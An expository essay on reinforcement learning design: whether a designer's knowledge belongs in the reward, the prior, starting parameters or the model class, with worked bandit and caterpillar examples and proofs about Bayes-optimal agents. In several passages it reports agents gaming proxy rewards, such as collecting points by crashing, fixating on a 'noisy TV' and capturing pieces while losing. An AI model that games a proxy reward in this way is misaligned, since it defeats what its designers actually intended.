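# Reward, prior, starting parameters or model structure: where a designer's knowledge should go in an agent

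## What a designer can build into an agent before it acts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn how to act from numerical feedback. The person who builds such a program usually knows something useful already. She may know that food in a simulated world tends to lie near water, or that one of two slot machines is probably broken. She can use that knowledge to change the feedback, give the program beliefs about the world before it has seen any of it, start it off with some of the learning already done, or restrict the kinds of world it can represent. Sometimes these methods are equivalent, but often the choice between them affects how well the program does.

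The program is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. Most programs use only a summary of the history, which doesn't hurt their performance if the summary contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The position on a chessboard is almost such a summary, but it leaves out castling rights and repetitions, which depend on earlier moves.

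At each step, the agent receives a reward along with its observation. The reward is a single number, and the agent tries to maximise the total. When there is no natural last step, the total may be infinite, so designers commonly discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

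### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

A designer who wants a chess program to win as often as possible can express that goal exactly with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But this reward arrives only once a game, after dozens of moves, and gives the agent little help in working out which of them were good. The designer might therefore add a reward for taking the opponent's queen, even though she does not care about queens as such. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, uses this example to distinguish the designer's objective, by which the designer judges the agent's behaviour, from the agent's reward, which the agent tries to maximise. Standard practice treats the two as the same. Sorg also points out that environments rarely contain a critic that supplies the reward, although textbook diagrams show it coming from the environment. Designers normally have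 to build the critic themselves, which makes the reward a design decision.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto draw the opposite lesson from almost the same example. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, they argue that a chess agent should get reward only for winning, because an agent rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game. They think designers should use rewards to specify what the agent should achieve and put knowledge about how to achieve it elsewhere.

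The effect of a bonus depends on its size and the player's strength. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, a bonus of 3 for capturing the queen makes it better to capture the queen and lose than to win without capturing it. A bonus of 0.05 would seldom sway a player who can see a forced win, and it might help one who can see only two moves ahead.

A gap between objective and reward can also be a mistake. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that optimise a proxy because the designer could not write down what she wanted, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies agents that confuse a person's instrumental goals with her final ones. Sorg instead assumes that the designer knows her own preferences and departs from them on purpose. Even then, the danger Sutton and Barto describe remains, because an agent given a queen bonus treats a means as an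 end.

The question of when to open this gap deliberately is fairly recent in this form. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached it through animal motivation, treating natural selection as the designer and fitness as the objective. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg, 2010) extended the framework to agents that learn a model of their world and to environments they can observe only in part. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then considered a human designer and asked whether an artificial agent should have the same goals as its designer. Sorg's thesis grew out of that work.

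### The optimal reward problem

The optimal reward problem is the problem of choosing the agent's reward that makes the agent score highest on the designer's objective:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle G(R), M \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big]$$

$F(h)$ is the designer's score for a complete history $h$, such as the number of games won or the amount of food eaten. $G(R)$ is the agent $G$ running with reward $R$, and $\langle G(R), M \rangle$ is the distribution of histories when that agent acts in environment $M$. The inner $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness within one environment, and the outer one averages over environments, which occur with probabilities $P$. For a human designer, $P$ is her best judgement of which environments the agent will meet. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards she is willing to consider, and $R^*$ is the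 best of them.

Sorg writes the formula with a single environment, which also covers the case of many, since a distribution over environments is equivalent to one environment that starts with a random draw from that distribution. He also notes that the score could depend on facts the agent never observes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise allows for a designer who sees more than her agent does.

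If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the designer's objective, written as a reward, then an agent given $R^*$ does at least as well on that objective, on average, as the same agent given the objective itself as its reward. This is because $R^*$ is the best member of $\mathcal{R}$, and the objective is also a member. The result holds even if the agent discounts future reward and the designer does not.

The guarantee holds only on average over $P$, so the changed reward can do worse in a particular environment. It also concerns the true best reward, which designers can rarely find. Sorg uses approximate searches instead and makes sure that the objective is always among the candidates. A designer who searched over starting beliefs, with her present choice in the set, would have the same guarantee for the same reason, so the argument cannot settle where her knowledge should go.

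A reward that differs from the designer's objective can produce large gains. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one lifetime to the next. Only eating counted towards the objective, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of future reward for every action in every state. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though the objective ignores it. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Performance peaked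 when the two values differed by 0.04, and some of the 3,240 rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent ate too seldom, which is the kind of failure Sutton and Barto worry about.

The best reward can even reverse the designer's ranking. Sorg built a world where a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1.0. To catch a fish, the agent must first carry a worm to the pond without eating it. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly rewarded worms and strongly penalized fish. An agent with that much time could learn to fish, but it would have too little time left to benefit, so it did better if it never tried.

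### Four channels for one piece of knowledge

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes policies, value estimates, representations, models and rewards as places where a designer can put knowledge. This report compares only four places, which it calls channels: the reward, the prior, the starting parameters and the model class. For example, a designer might know that food is usually near water.

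To put this in the reward, she adds a reward bonus to her own objective, such as 0.02 for each step the agent spends within two squares of water. The agent will still value being near water after it learns that all the food in this particular world is on a dry hill, because no observation can show a reward to be false.

The prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to possible environments before it has any experience. The designer might put 80% on maps where the food lies within two squares of water and spread the other 20% over the rest. The agent is rewarded only for food. It heads for water because it expects to find food there, and if it keeps finding none, it lowers the probability it gives to those maps.

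Starting parameters are the value estimates or network weights an agent has before it begins to learn. A Q-learning agent normally starts with estimates at or near zero. The designer can set the estimates for moves towards water a little higher, and experience will gradually overwrite them. This is easy when the estimates are stored in a table but hard in a neural network, where no single weight stands for "towards water". *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a reason for using the reward instead, which is that it can be hard to program prior knowledge into a deep network before it learns and easy to write a bonus.

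The model class is the set of environments an agent can represent. If the designer allows only maps with food within two squares of water, a usual pattern becomes a strict rule, and the agent cannot represent food it finds on a hill far from water. A less restrictive model has one adjustable number for the typical distance between food and water, shared by every pond, so the agent can use what it finds at one pond to predict where food is near the others. Designers also build in knowledge this way unintentionally. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that approximating value estimates with a linear formula or a neural network already introduces implicit prior knowledge.

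The prior and the model class are closely related. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designer first specifies a space of possible dynamics and then places a prior over it. An environment outside that space effectively has probability zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

Zheng and colleagues say that a reward captures "what" the agent should strive for, while a policy captures "how" it should behave. Knowledge in the reward takes effect more slowly because the agent must first learn from it. They expect the better place for knowledge to depend on which knowledge is useful in the task, and do not claim that the reward is better in general.

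### Agents that plan through their own learning

Judging the reward against the other channels requires a picture of an agent with nothing wrong with it. The usual choice is the Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises its expected total reward under its prior and counts the value of what it will learn along the way:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{M} p(M)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; M, \pi \Big]$$

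Here $p(M)$ is the agent's prior probability for environment $M$, $r_t$ is its reward at step $t$, and $\pi$ ranges over all policies that map histories to actions. After each observation, the agent multiplies each environment's probability by the probability of the observation in that environment, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When it plans, it applies the same update to possible future observations. For each action, it considers what it might observe, what it would then believe, and how it would act on that belief, and it repeats this through the final step.

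Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a certain reward of 21. Crossing to a neighbouring bush carries a penalty of 5, and there is a one in ten chance that the bush is the richer food source. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to future rewards, the Bayes-optimal policy is to try the bush, since it can stay there if the bush is good and otherwise return to the weed for ever. If it discounts future rewards heavily, it should stay on the weed. Its reward doesn't include curiosity in either case. In the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike often treats the Bayes-optimal policy as purely exploiting for convenience, but concedes that this is not strictly true, because the agent does explore when exploring is Bayes-optimal.

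An agent can fall short by having a wrong prior or by being bounded. A prior is right if it equals the designer's own best probabilities over environments, and wrong otherwise. A right prior can still be badly mistaken about the world, because the designer's probabilities can be. An agent is bounded if its planning, memory or model falls short of what the best behaviour needs. Nearly every real agent is bounded, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the length of the plan. Changing the reward does not help a Bayes-optimal agent with the right prior.

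### Ten pulls

A small bandit problem lets us check such claims by hand. Bandit problems, named after the one-armed bandit (a slot machine), are among the simplest problems in which an agent must choose between using what it knows and finding out more.

An agent has ten pulls to divide between two arms. The safe arm pays 0.5 every time. The second arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent does not know which. The designer assigns probability 0.4 to its paying 1, and she wants to maximize the total payout over the ten pulls, without discounting. If the agent pulls only the safe arm, it collects 5 and learns nothing about the second arm. A single pull of the second arm would show what that arm pays every time.

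The designer can use all four channels. The agent's prior is one number, its starting probability that the second arm pays, and the only correct value is 0.4. A reward bonus would be an extra amount for pulling the second arm. The starting parameters of a simple learner would be its initial estimates of the two arms' values. The model class matters because an agent that could only represent arms paying out at random, independently on each pull, could not conclude from one empty pull that the second arm will never pay.

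## Why the right prior and full planning leave the reward nothing to add

A Bayes-optimal agent with the right prior needs no bonus to try the second arm. If its first pull of that arm pays, it stays there and collects 10 in all. If the first pull is empty, it goes back to the safe arm and collects 4.5 from the nine pulls that remain. Trying the second arm first is therefore worth

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4.5 = 6.7,$$

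against 5 for staying on the safe arm throughout. Waiting does not help, since each safe pull before the experiment lowers the expected total by 0.2. No policy earns more than 6.7 on average.

A designer might add a bonus to every pull of the second arm. If the bonus is below 0.5, the agent behaves as before, because after an empty pull the safe arm is worth more than the bonus alone. If the bonus is above 0.5, the agent stays on the second arm even when it pays nothing. Not counting the bonus, it then earns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, an average of 4, which is worse than never trying the arm. A penalty above about 0.37 a pull also does harm, because the agent then never tries the second arm and earns 5.

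The agent explores here because it can use what it finds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same behaviour in AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal under a prior that covers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is certain enough, whereas a novelty bonus rewards anything new, whether or not it is useful.

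### The proof

Write $V_M(\pi)$ for the designer's expected score when policy $\pi$ runs in environment $M$. Averaged over her probabilities $P$, her expected score for the policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_M P(M)\, V_M(\pi).$$

1. Suppose she gives an agent some reward $R$. However the agent learns or plans, its behaviour amounts to some policy $\pi_R$. The reward affects her score only through that policy, so her expected score is $J(\pi_R)$.
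2. $J(\pi_R)$ cannot exceed the maximum of $J$ over all policies.
3. A Bayes-optimal agent with her objective as its reward chooses the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises $\sum_M p(M)\, V_M(\pi)$, where $p$ is its prior. If the prior is right, $p = P$ and this sum is $J(\pi)$. The agent therefore attains the maximum.
4. Hence $J(\pi_R) \le J(\pi^*)$ for every $R$. Another reward can tie, if it leads to a policy that also attains the maximum, but it cannot do better.

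This works only if a maximum exists. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum.

Step 3 treats the agent as if it chose a whole policy at the start, but choosing one action at a time, as a running agent does, is equivalent. The agent's choices after an unrewarded pull don't limit its choices after a rewarded one, so it can find the best continuation for each history separately, using its updated probabilities. This calculation produced the 6.7 above.

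The reward must also depend only on the history. A bonus that depended on something the agent cannot otherwise observe would give it new information, which can raise the maximum. Lidayan and colleagues rule this out in their analysis of bonuses by assuming that the agent knows the bonus formula from the start.

Finally, the agent must add up rewards over time the same way the designer does. Sorg observes that designers often use agents that discount future reward and then judge them on the undiscounted total. Such an agent has a different goal from its designer even if the two agree on the reward at every step.

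The proof also applies if the designer changes the starting parameters or narrows the model class instead of changing the reward, because the result is still some policy and no policy beats the maximum.

### Sorg's four agents

Sorg reached the same conclusion by comparing four agents, each the best of its kind by the designer's objective. The designer chooses either among the agents her computer can run or among all rules that turn histories into actions. In each case, the agent's reward is either her objective or whatever reward works best.

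| | Agents her computer can run | Any agent at all |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is the objective | A | B |
| Reward chosen to work best | C | D |

Each wider choice still includes the old options, so B and C each do at least as well as A, and D does at least as well as any of them. Sorg then argues that B equals D, because the best unrestricted agent with the objective as its reward already maximises the objective. In terms of the designer's expected score,

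$$A \le C \le B = D.$$

A changed reward can therefore at most close the gap between A and B. Sorg's main claim is that a changed reward closes part of that gap in many environments. The gain shrinks as better agents become feasible, and in Sorg's planning-depth experiment it falls to zero once the agent can look far enough ahead.

The equality began as a conjecture in 2010, when Sorg and colleagues compared six agents and proposed that an unrestricted agent would gain nothing from a different reward. The extra two agents had whatever settings the designer favoured. The printed conjecture mistakenly compares a restricted agent with an unrestricted one, since the reason they give applies only to the two unrestricted agents. Sorg's 2011 thesis compares those two and replaces the conjecture with a one-sentence argument.

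That argument is nearly true by definition, since agent B can be any rule, including the one D follows. The Bayesian proof is a little more informative, because it describes an agent that could work out the best rule itself, given only the designer's probabilities and her objective.

### Average performance and performance in each environment

The maximum in the proof is an average weighted by the designer's probabilities. In the ten-pull problem, the agent earns 10 if the second arm is good and 4.5 if it is not. The second case is more likely, and an agent that never left the safe arm would have earned 5 in it. A penalty of 0.4 on the second arm would secure that extra 0.5, but the agent would then earn 5 instead of 10 when the arm is good.

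An agent that knew from the start which arm was better would earn 10 or 5, an average of 7. An agent that has to find out earns 0.3 less, and no reward based on the history can make up the difference. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) calls the informed agent's policy "utopic". *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out that the Bayes-optimal policy cannot outperform it in any particular environment.

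Sometimes a Bayes-optimal agent is right never to find out whether another option is better. In the caterpillar example of Lidayan and colleagues, the neighbouring bush gives a reward of 150 a step if it is rich and nothing if it is not. With a discount factor of 0.95, they calculate that staying on the weed is worth 420 and that checking the bush first is worth 600. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same formula gives 105 for staying and about 100.5 for checking, so the caterpillar stays. The switch comes a little below 0.82. Eating the weed teaches the caterpillar nothing about the bush, so it faces the same choice at every step and always stays. It does so even in the one world out of ten where the bush is rich and moving there would have been worth 595, after subtracting what it loses on the trip.

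A bonus large enough to send this caterpillar to the bush would make it much better off in that one world, but it would lose more in the other nine combined, and the average would fall from 105 to 100.5.

The answer changes if the designer uses a discount factor of 0.95 while the agent uses 0.8. By the designer's measure, the caterpillar that stays put scores 420 out of a possible 600, and a one-off bonus of 5 for its first visit to the bush is just enough to make it go. This does not contradict the proof, because an agent that discounts more heavily than its designer is not maximising her objective.

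### The designer's beliefs and the cost of planning

The guarantee depends on how accurate the designer's beliefs are. Suppose the second arm pays in only one out of twenty machines like hers. She expects her agent to earn 6.7, but over many machines it will average about 4.8. With a penalty that kept it on the safe arm, it would have earned 5.

But she has no reason to add that penalty, because by her own probabilities it would lower the score. If she learned the true frequency, she could add the penalty, but she could also change the prior from 0.4 to 0.05, and the agent would then stay on the safe arm without it. Evidence that would justify a different reward would also justify a different prior. The reward is therefore the better place for her knowledge only if she cannot put it in the prior, or if the agent cannot plan well enough to use it.

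Someone who rejects a prior also has no reason to favor a policy because it is optimal under that prior. Leike and Hutter prove that every computable policy, including one that does nothing, is nearly optimal under some prior over computable environments. Some priors even keep an agent from ever exploring.

The requirement of full planning is even harder to meet. An agent with two actions and two possible observations per step has about a million possible histories after ten steps and about $10^{60}$ after a hundred. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, call exact Bayesian planning intractable and look for approximations. *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) cites two older results on planning with uncertain beliefs in general. With a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as problems grow.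 With no last step, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

AIXI is an extreme example. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program can find AIXI's choices by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but that a program can do this for a slightly suboptimal version.

### Agents that stop exploring

The most serious objection to the no-gain result comes from research on whether Bayes-optimal agents eventually behave well. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class, the gap between its expected future reward and the best still available shrinks to zero. A weaker version requires this only of the gap's average over time. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, conjectured that it met the weaker version. Orseau showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, first in a 2010 paper and then in *Asymptotic non-learnability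 of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017) states the theorem for every Bayes-optimal agent whose class includes all computable environments. At some point the agent decides that its present policy is good enough and that further exploration is not worth the reward it expects to lose.

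The usual remedy looks much like a changed reward. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, follows the Bayes-optimal policy until the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, and then seeks only information for a while. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a time as if that environment were the true one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes adding occasional random actions to a relative of AIXI to obtain a similar guarantee. So it seems that an urge to explore can improve even an agent that plans perfectly.

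It does improve the agent, but by a different standard that ignores the reward lost while exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example similar to the ten pulls. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards, or never gives any. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "never" and 1/4 to "from the start", spreads the rest over later dates, and has a discount factor of 0.9.

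If values are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 at every step forever is worth 0.5, trying the second action immediately is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore early. Once a try at step 100 has failed, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent gives up. An asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying forever because the rewards might begin at step 1,000,000, even though it expects to lose reward on nearly every try.

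Exploration can be much more harmful in dangerous environments. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 it is either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. They assume only that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. Such an agent can never rule out that trying something once more will lead to such reward, so it has to keep trying everything, including whatever might destroy it. An agent stuck in a trap also counts as optimal by this standard, because it can do no better from inside the trap. For these reasons, they consider AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable.

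Leike and Hutter had similar doubts. They point out that BayesExp must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Leike ends the lecture slides *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) by asking whether we want asymptotic optimality at all.

So the two results are compatible. Orseau's theorem is about the long run in every environment, while the no-gain proof is about the designer's average, including the reward lost while learning. Some agents meet both standards. Leike and Hutter cite the case where an agent can always get from any state to any other and looks further ahead as time goes on, which makes the Bayes-optimal policy asymptotically optimal too.

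A designer might still want the extra exploration because she cares more about the distant future than her discounting implies. In that case, she has misstated her objective and should correct it. A better reason is distrust of her prior. If she can quantify her doubts, she should include them in the prior, and the agent will then explore as much as they warrant. But if she can't quantify them, or the agent can't represent them, the prior doesn't fully capture what she believes, and a reward for exploring may do more good than harm.

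## How a changed reward makes up for a wrong prior

Suppose the agent in the ten-pull problem starts with the wrong prior. The designer still thinks the second arm pays with probability 0.4, but the agent puts the probability at only 0.05. It plans perfectly, so it values trying that arm first at

$$0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 4.5 = 4.775,$$

and it values staying on the safe arm at 5. It therefore pulls the safe arm ten times. By the designer's probabilities it gives up 1.7 of the 6.7 it could have earned. Experience never corrects the mistake, because the safe arm's payouts carry no news about the other arm.

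An agent that makes the opposite error, believing 0.4 when the right figure is 0.05, loses much less, only 0.225 on average. This is because the optimist sees the evidence against its belief, which the pessimist never gets. More time would also help the pessimist, since with 20 or more pulls left, even an agent that starts at 0.05 finds the second arm worth trying once.

### Two simple bonuses

The designer can repair the ten-pull agent with a one-off bonus for its first pull of the second arm. Any bonus above 0.225 works, however large, because the agent can collect it only once and so it doesn't affect later choices. The agent tries the arm, stays if the arm pays and leaves if it doesn't, and its average payout (not counting the bonus) rises to 6.7.

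A bonus $b$ on every pull of the second arm is harder to set. The agent now values trying the arm at

$$0.05 \times 10(1+b) + 0.95 \times (b + 4.5) = 4.775 + 1.45b,$$

which exceeds 5 only if $b$ is above about 0.155. As with the right prior, $b$ must also be below 0.5, or the agent will never leave an empty arm. The range between these limits shrinks as the agent gets more pessimistic. An agent that starts at 0.001 needs a bonus between about 0.490 and 0.5 on every pull, whereas a one-off bonus of 0.495 or anything larger would do.

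The designer doesn't need exact probabilities for either bonus. If the second arm pays with probability $p$, trying it is worth $4.5 + 5.5p$, which is more than 5 when $p$ is above 1/11. So she only has to be confident that the true probability is above 1/11 and that the agent's is below it. But she could use the same rough knowledge to fix the prior, since any value above 1/11 makes the agent try the arm.

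### Reweighting the reward

A more general correction works in any environment and needs no tuning. For a given policy, the probability of a history $h$ is the probability $\pi(h)$ that the policy chooses the actions in $h$, times the probability that the environment responds to those actions with the observations in $h$. Averaged over environments, the second probability is $P(h)$ under the designer's probabilities and $p(h)$ under the agent's prior.

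Let $r(h)$ be the reward at the last step of $h$, and let $t$ be the number of that step. The policy's expected total reward under the right prior is

$$\sum_h \pi(h)\, P(h)\, \gamma^{t} r(h) \;=\; \sum_h \pi(h)\, p(h)\, \gamma^{t} \left[ \frac{P(h)}{p(h)}\, r(h) \right].$$

The left side is what the designer wants the agent to maximise. The right side is what an agent with the wrong prior computes if she multiplies each reward by the weight $w(h) = P(h)/p(h)$. The two are equal for every policy, so the agent ranks policies as she would with the right prior. The same weights work for every policy because the factor $\pi(h)$ appears in the history's probability under both priors and cancels from their ratio.

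In the ten-pull problem, the weight is 1 until the agent tries the second arm. After a payout it is 0.4/0.05 = 8, and after an empty pull it is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.632. The agent still believes that the arm has only a 5% chance of paying, but it now values a first try at

$$0.05 \times 8 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 0.632 \times 4.5 = 6.7.$$

The weight applies to everything the agent earns after the first try, including payouts from the safe arm. It can therefore change whether the agent tries the second arm, but it can't make the agent stay on an arm once the agent has found that it pays nothing.

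In general, $w(h)$ is the average of $P(M)/p(M)$ over environments, weighted by the agent's beliefs after $h$. Once the agent has worked out which environment it is in, $w(h)$ settles at a constant, and multiplying all future rewards by a positive constant doesn't change any decision.

The weights also don't depend on the reward. If the safe arm gave a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the weights of 8 and 0.632 would still be correct, but the agent would need a one-off bonus above 0.37, so a designer who had settled on 0.3 would have to choose a new one.

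### Conditions for the reweighting

The reward must be able to depend on the whole history. For instance, a reward that depends only on the current pull can't apply the weight of 8 to a later payout from the safe arm. Such a reward may still produce the right behaviour, as the bonus on every pull does within its narrow range, but the identity no longer guarantees it. The agent must also plan fully, as the Bayes-optimal agent does, and know the weights in advance so that it doesn't mistake a larger reward for evidence about the environment.

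The wrong prior must not give probability zero to anything that can happen. If the agent is certain that the second arm is empty, multiplying the arm's payouts by 8 or by 8 million leaves their expected value at zero. A one-off bonus above 0.5 would still get the agent to try the arm. But if the arm then paid, Bayes' rule would require a division by zero. An agent that simply went on believing the arm was empty would return to the safe one, and its average payout would be

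$$0.4 \times 5.5 + 0.6 \times 4.5 = 4.9.$$

The agent would have earned 5 without the bonus. The designer could fix this by adding a second bonus, of more than 0.5, for every pull of the second arm after a payout. But she would then be writing out the right action for each history and rewarding the agent for taking it. She can produce any behaviour she likes this way, but only by doing all the planning herself.

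Computing the exact weights also requires $P(h)$, which comes from the right prior. A designer who has that prior and can install it doesn't need the weights. Lidayan and colleagues make the related, more general point that anyone who could compute the ideal bonus exactly could also compute the Bayes-optimal behaviour, and wouldn't need a bonus.

The designer needs less than that to set the weights, since she only has to know the probability of each history and can leave the planning to the agent. The weights are useful if she knows the right probabilities but can't edit the agent's, as with a pretrained language model, where the same identity applies.

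### Choices do not separate beliefs from values

Decision theorists found the same identity when trying to infer a person's beliefs and desires from her choices. In the standard theory, for each action, she multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of what she would get in that state, and adds the products. She then chooses the action with the largest sum. Because her choice depends only on these products, she makes the same choices if we double the probability of one state, halve the utility of everything in it and rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

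Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with prizes in two currencies. In a simplified version, tomorrow's exchange rate will be either 100 or 150 yen to the dollar. A woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if the rate is 100 and a ticket that pays a dollar if it is 150. Her indifference could mean that a dollar is worth the same to her at both rates and she thinks the rates equally likely. It could also mean that a yen is worth the same to her at both rates and she gives the 100-yen rate a probability of 0.6.

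Rubin (2011), in *Prior Bayes*, dates his version of the result to 1947, though he didn't publish it until 1987. He assumed that a person evaluates actions consistently within each state of nature. It follows that when she doesn't know the state, her evaluation must be an integral (in simple cases, a weighted sum) of her evaluations in each state. The argument doesn't divide each weight into a probability and a scale for utility, which Rubin called "the non-separability of utility from prior" in the title of the 1987 paper.

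The usual theory derives a unique prior only by assuming that a given prize has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the axioms don't imply this and that no choice could test it. Without this assumption, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

This is a problem for someone studying people. A medical decision, for example, should probably combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's values, which requires separating each person's probabilities from their values. But the same fact helps a designer who can't change what the agent believes about an environment $M$. She can multiply the value of everything that happens in $M$ by $P(M)/p(M)$, and the agent will make the same choices as if she had corrected the belief. Its predictions will still reflect the old belief, so if asked how likely the second arm is to pay, it would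 answer 5%, which matters if anyone relies on the answer.

### Matching the bonus to the misjudgement

In practice, designers rarely compute weights. They add a bonus for novelty, or for getting closer to a goal, and see whether it helps. Lidayan and colleagues explain when it should. They start from a formula for what an agent loses by acting on mistaken estimates:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t \big( V^*(h_t) - Q^*(h_t, a_t) \big) \Big].$$

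$V^*(h_t)$ is the most reward the agent could expect from history $h_t$ onwards under the right prior. $Q^*(h_t, a_t)$ is the reward it could expect under that prior if it first took $a_t$, the action its own estimates rank highest, and then acted optimally. The loss at each step is $V^*(h_t) - Q^*(h_t, a_t)$, and the total loss is the sum of these losses along the histories the agent goes through.

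In the ten-pull problem, the pessimistic agent loses 0.2 on each of its first eight pulls because it keeps putting off trying the second arm. It loses 0.1 on the ninth. It loses nothing on the last pull, since there is no time left to use what it might learn and the safe arm really is better. The losses add up to 1.7, as before.

The formula also shows why a crude bonus can work perfectly. An agent with wrong estimates loses nothing as long as they rank the best action first, so a bonus only has to move that action to the top.

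Lidayan and colleagues then divide the true value of the agent's situation in two. The value of opportunity is what the agent's present physical state would be worth, under optimal behaviour, if it had learned nothing since it started. The value of information is how much more (or less) the state is worth given what it has learned:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{information}}.$$

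Here $s$ is the physical state, $h$ is the history, and $h_0$ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything.

If an agent has nine pulls left and hasn't tried the second arm, its position is worth 6 by the designer's probabilities. After a payout from that arm the position is worth 9, so the information is worth 3. After an empty pull it is worth 4.5, so the information is worth −1.5. This value is negative because an empty pull lowers the payout the agent can expect, even though the agent is better off knowing. The average value of the information, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.3. Trying the arm lowers the expected immediate payout by 0.1 (0.4 against 0.5), so the net gain is 0.2.

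The pessimistic agent expects that trying the arm would lose it 0.45 in immediate reward and gain it 0.225 in information. Most of its error is therefore about the arm's reward, and only a little is about what it would learn. A bonus for trying new things still fixes its behaviour.

Lidayan and colleagues sort existing bonuses by the value they signal, which also indicates the misjudgement each can correct:

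| What the agent gets wrong | Bonus or penalty | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It undervalues information | Reward for rarely visited states | A screen that shows endless new but useless images |
| It undervalues a good position | Reward for points scored | A race in which an agent can collect points by crashing |
| It overvalues a dangerous position | Penalty for unpredictable outcomes | A busy but harmless street |
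| It undervalues information and overlooks danger | Reward for having varied and predictable effects on the world | Largely untested outside small environments |

The bonuses in the first three rows fail for the same reason: each tracks something that usually goes along with value but doesn't in that environment. A penalty for surprise suits a driverless taxi that has no built-in fear of erratic drivers, since it would otherwise learn about them by having accidents. But if the measure of surprise includes the changing advertisements in Times Square, the taxi will take pointless detours around the square. Optimism can also do serious harm in the taxi's case, unlike in the ten-pull problem.

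Rewards for surprise can fail just as badly. Lidayan and colleagues built a world with eight states in a line, where the agent starts at one end and the reward is at the other. Near the start is a "noisy TV" that switches at random between two of the states. The agent received a curiosity bonus for each error in its predictions. When the bonus was scaled up by a factor of 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch the TV and collected almost none of the real reward. Watching the TV has no value of information, because nothing the agent could learn there would help it collect more of the real reward.

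The fourth row is about empowerment, a reward for having many possible actions with predictable effects. In tests with predators or flowing lava, it led agents to barricade themselves into a corner. Lidayan and colleagues explain this behaviour by the reward's two parts. One encourages the agent to try varied actions, including placing barricades. The other penalises states where its actions stop having predictable effects, such as being eaten. Researchers had mostly described empowerment as a drive towards positions of influence, such as the centre of a room, which didn't explain why agents would barricade themselves into a corner.

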